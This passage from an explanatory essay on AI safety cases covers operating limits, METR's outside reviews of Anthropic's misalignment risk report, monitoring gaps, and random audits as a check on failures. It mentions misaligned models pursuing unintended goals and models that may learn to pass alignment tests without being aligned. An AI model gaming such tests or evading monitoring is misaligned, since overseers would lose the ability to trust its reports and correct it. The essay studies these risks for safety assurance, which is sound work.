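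Such a limit makes sense because a car must be able to stop within the distance at which it detects obstacles. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop. If it detects an obstacle 46 metres away, it has about 1.1 seconds before it must start braking. If fog cuts the detection range to 25 metres, the same calculation with the same 1.1 seconds gives a maximum speed of about 40 km/h. The calculation does not require new fog to resemble the fog in a calibration set.

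The calculation assumes that the road provides enough grip and that the car knows its current detection range. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need about 140 metres to stop. Engineers can measure grip and test sensors, so these assumptions are much easier to check than a claim about all future images. But the car can stay within the limits and still be in danger, for example if it fails to recognise an object on a clear, dry road.

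Open-ended language tasks have no equivalent, because nobody knows of a measurable quantity that separates the requests a model will handle safely from the rest. Engineers can restrict a prompt's length or language, but a harmless request and a harmful one may have the same length and nearly the same words. No law like the one for stopping distances connects these quantities to failure. Designers also cannot list a narrow set of permitted conditions for a general-purpose chatbot, because it is meant to accept almost any subject.

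A limit on what an AI system can do, such as how much money it can spend or which computers it can reach, works for familiar and unfamiliar prompts alike, provided that it is enforced. In incidents that Anthropic described, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

### Outside review

People outside a company can examine its whole safety argument, including assumptions that its own staff have stopped questioning. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low,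 but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This doubt weakens the evidence for the favourable conclusion. A check adds little when it would often give the same result whether the risk is low or high. As an invented example, suppose a method indicates low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 80% confident that the risk was low should become only 86% confident after a favourable result.

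Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who rely only on a company's own report can find gaps in its argument, but they are unlikely to discover evidence that the company overlooked. The internal version still included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

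METR had more access for two assessments in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared almost four months after that date, too late to prevent harm from the models as they were in July. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that there were redactions and describe many of them, but readers cannot examine the redacted evidence.

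Even with full access, an outside reviewer would still have to decide what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. A reviewer who uses the same tests may well make the same mistake as the company, much as two similar detectors miss the same inputs. Still, having to show evidence to someone else can be useful. Anthropic might not have found its fourth incident if it had not had to prepare transcripts for METR.

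### Where the regress stops

A random audit measures failures on the deployment data themselves, so it does not matter how much those data differ from past data. Adding another detector would not remove the problem, because that detector's assumptions would also need checking.

Continuous audits can also limit future failures. Suppose auditors examine a random 1% of accepted inputs as they arrive, whatever those inputs contain. They miss k failures in a row with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is about 5% for k = 299. They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the first 299 failures, and on average the first one they find is the hundredth. If they examine 10% of inputs, these figures fall to 29 and 10. If labels arrive late, the system can make more errors while the auditors wait for them.

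This argument holds for any sequence of inputs, whatever their distribution, even if an adversary chooses them without knowing which cases the auditors will examine. It does assume that the draw is random, that auditors recognise failures, that someone then acts, and that the organisation can tolerate perhaps a few hundred failures before that person acts. Managers can test their auditors with known cases and decide how many failures they can accept. A translation service for restaurant menus can probably accept several hundred, so for such a service the regress ends with this check.

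If even one failure is unacceptable, finding it afterwards is not enough. Operating limits can prevent some failures where a well-tested theory, such as mechanics, connects a measurement to the danger. Where no such theory exists, the safety case depends on its developers having thought of every serious way the system could fail. Anthropic states this assumption explicitly as one of the eight claims in its argument about misalignment, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Critics can refute the claim by finding a danger the developers overlooked, but no amount of data can prove it. The regress therefore ends here in a judgement about what people have foreseen.
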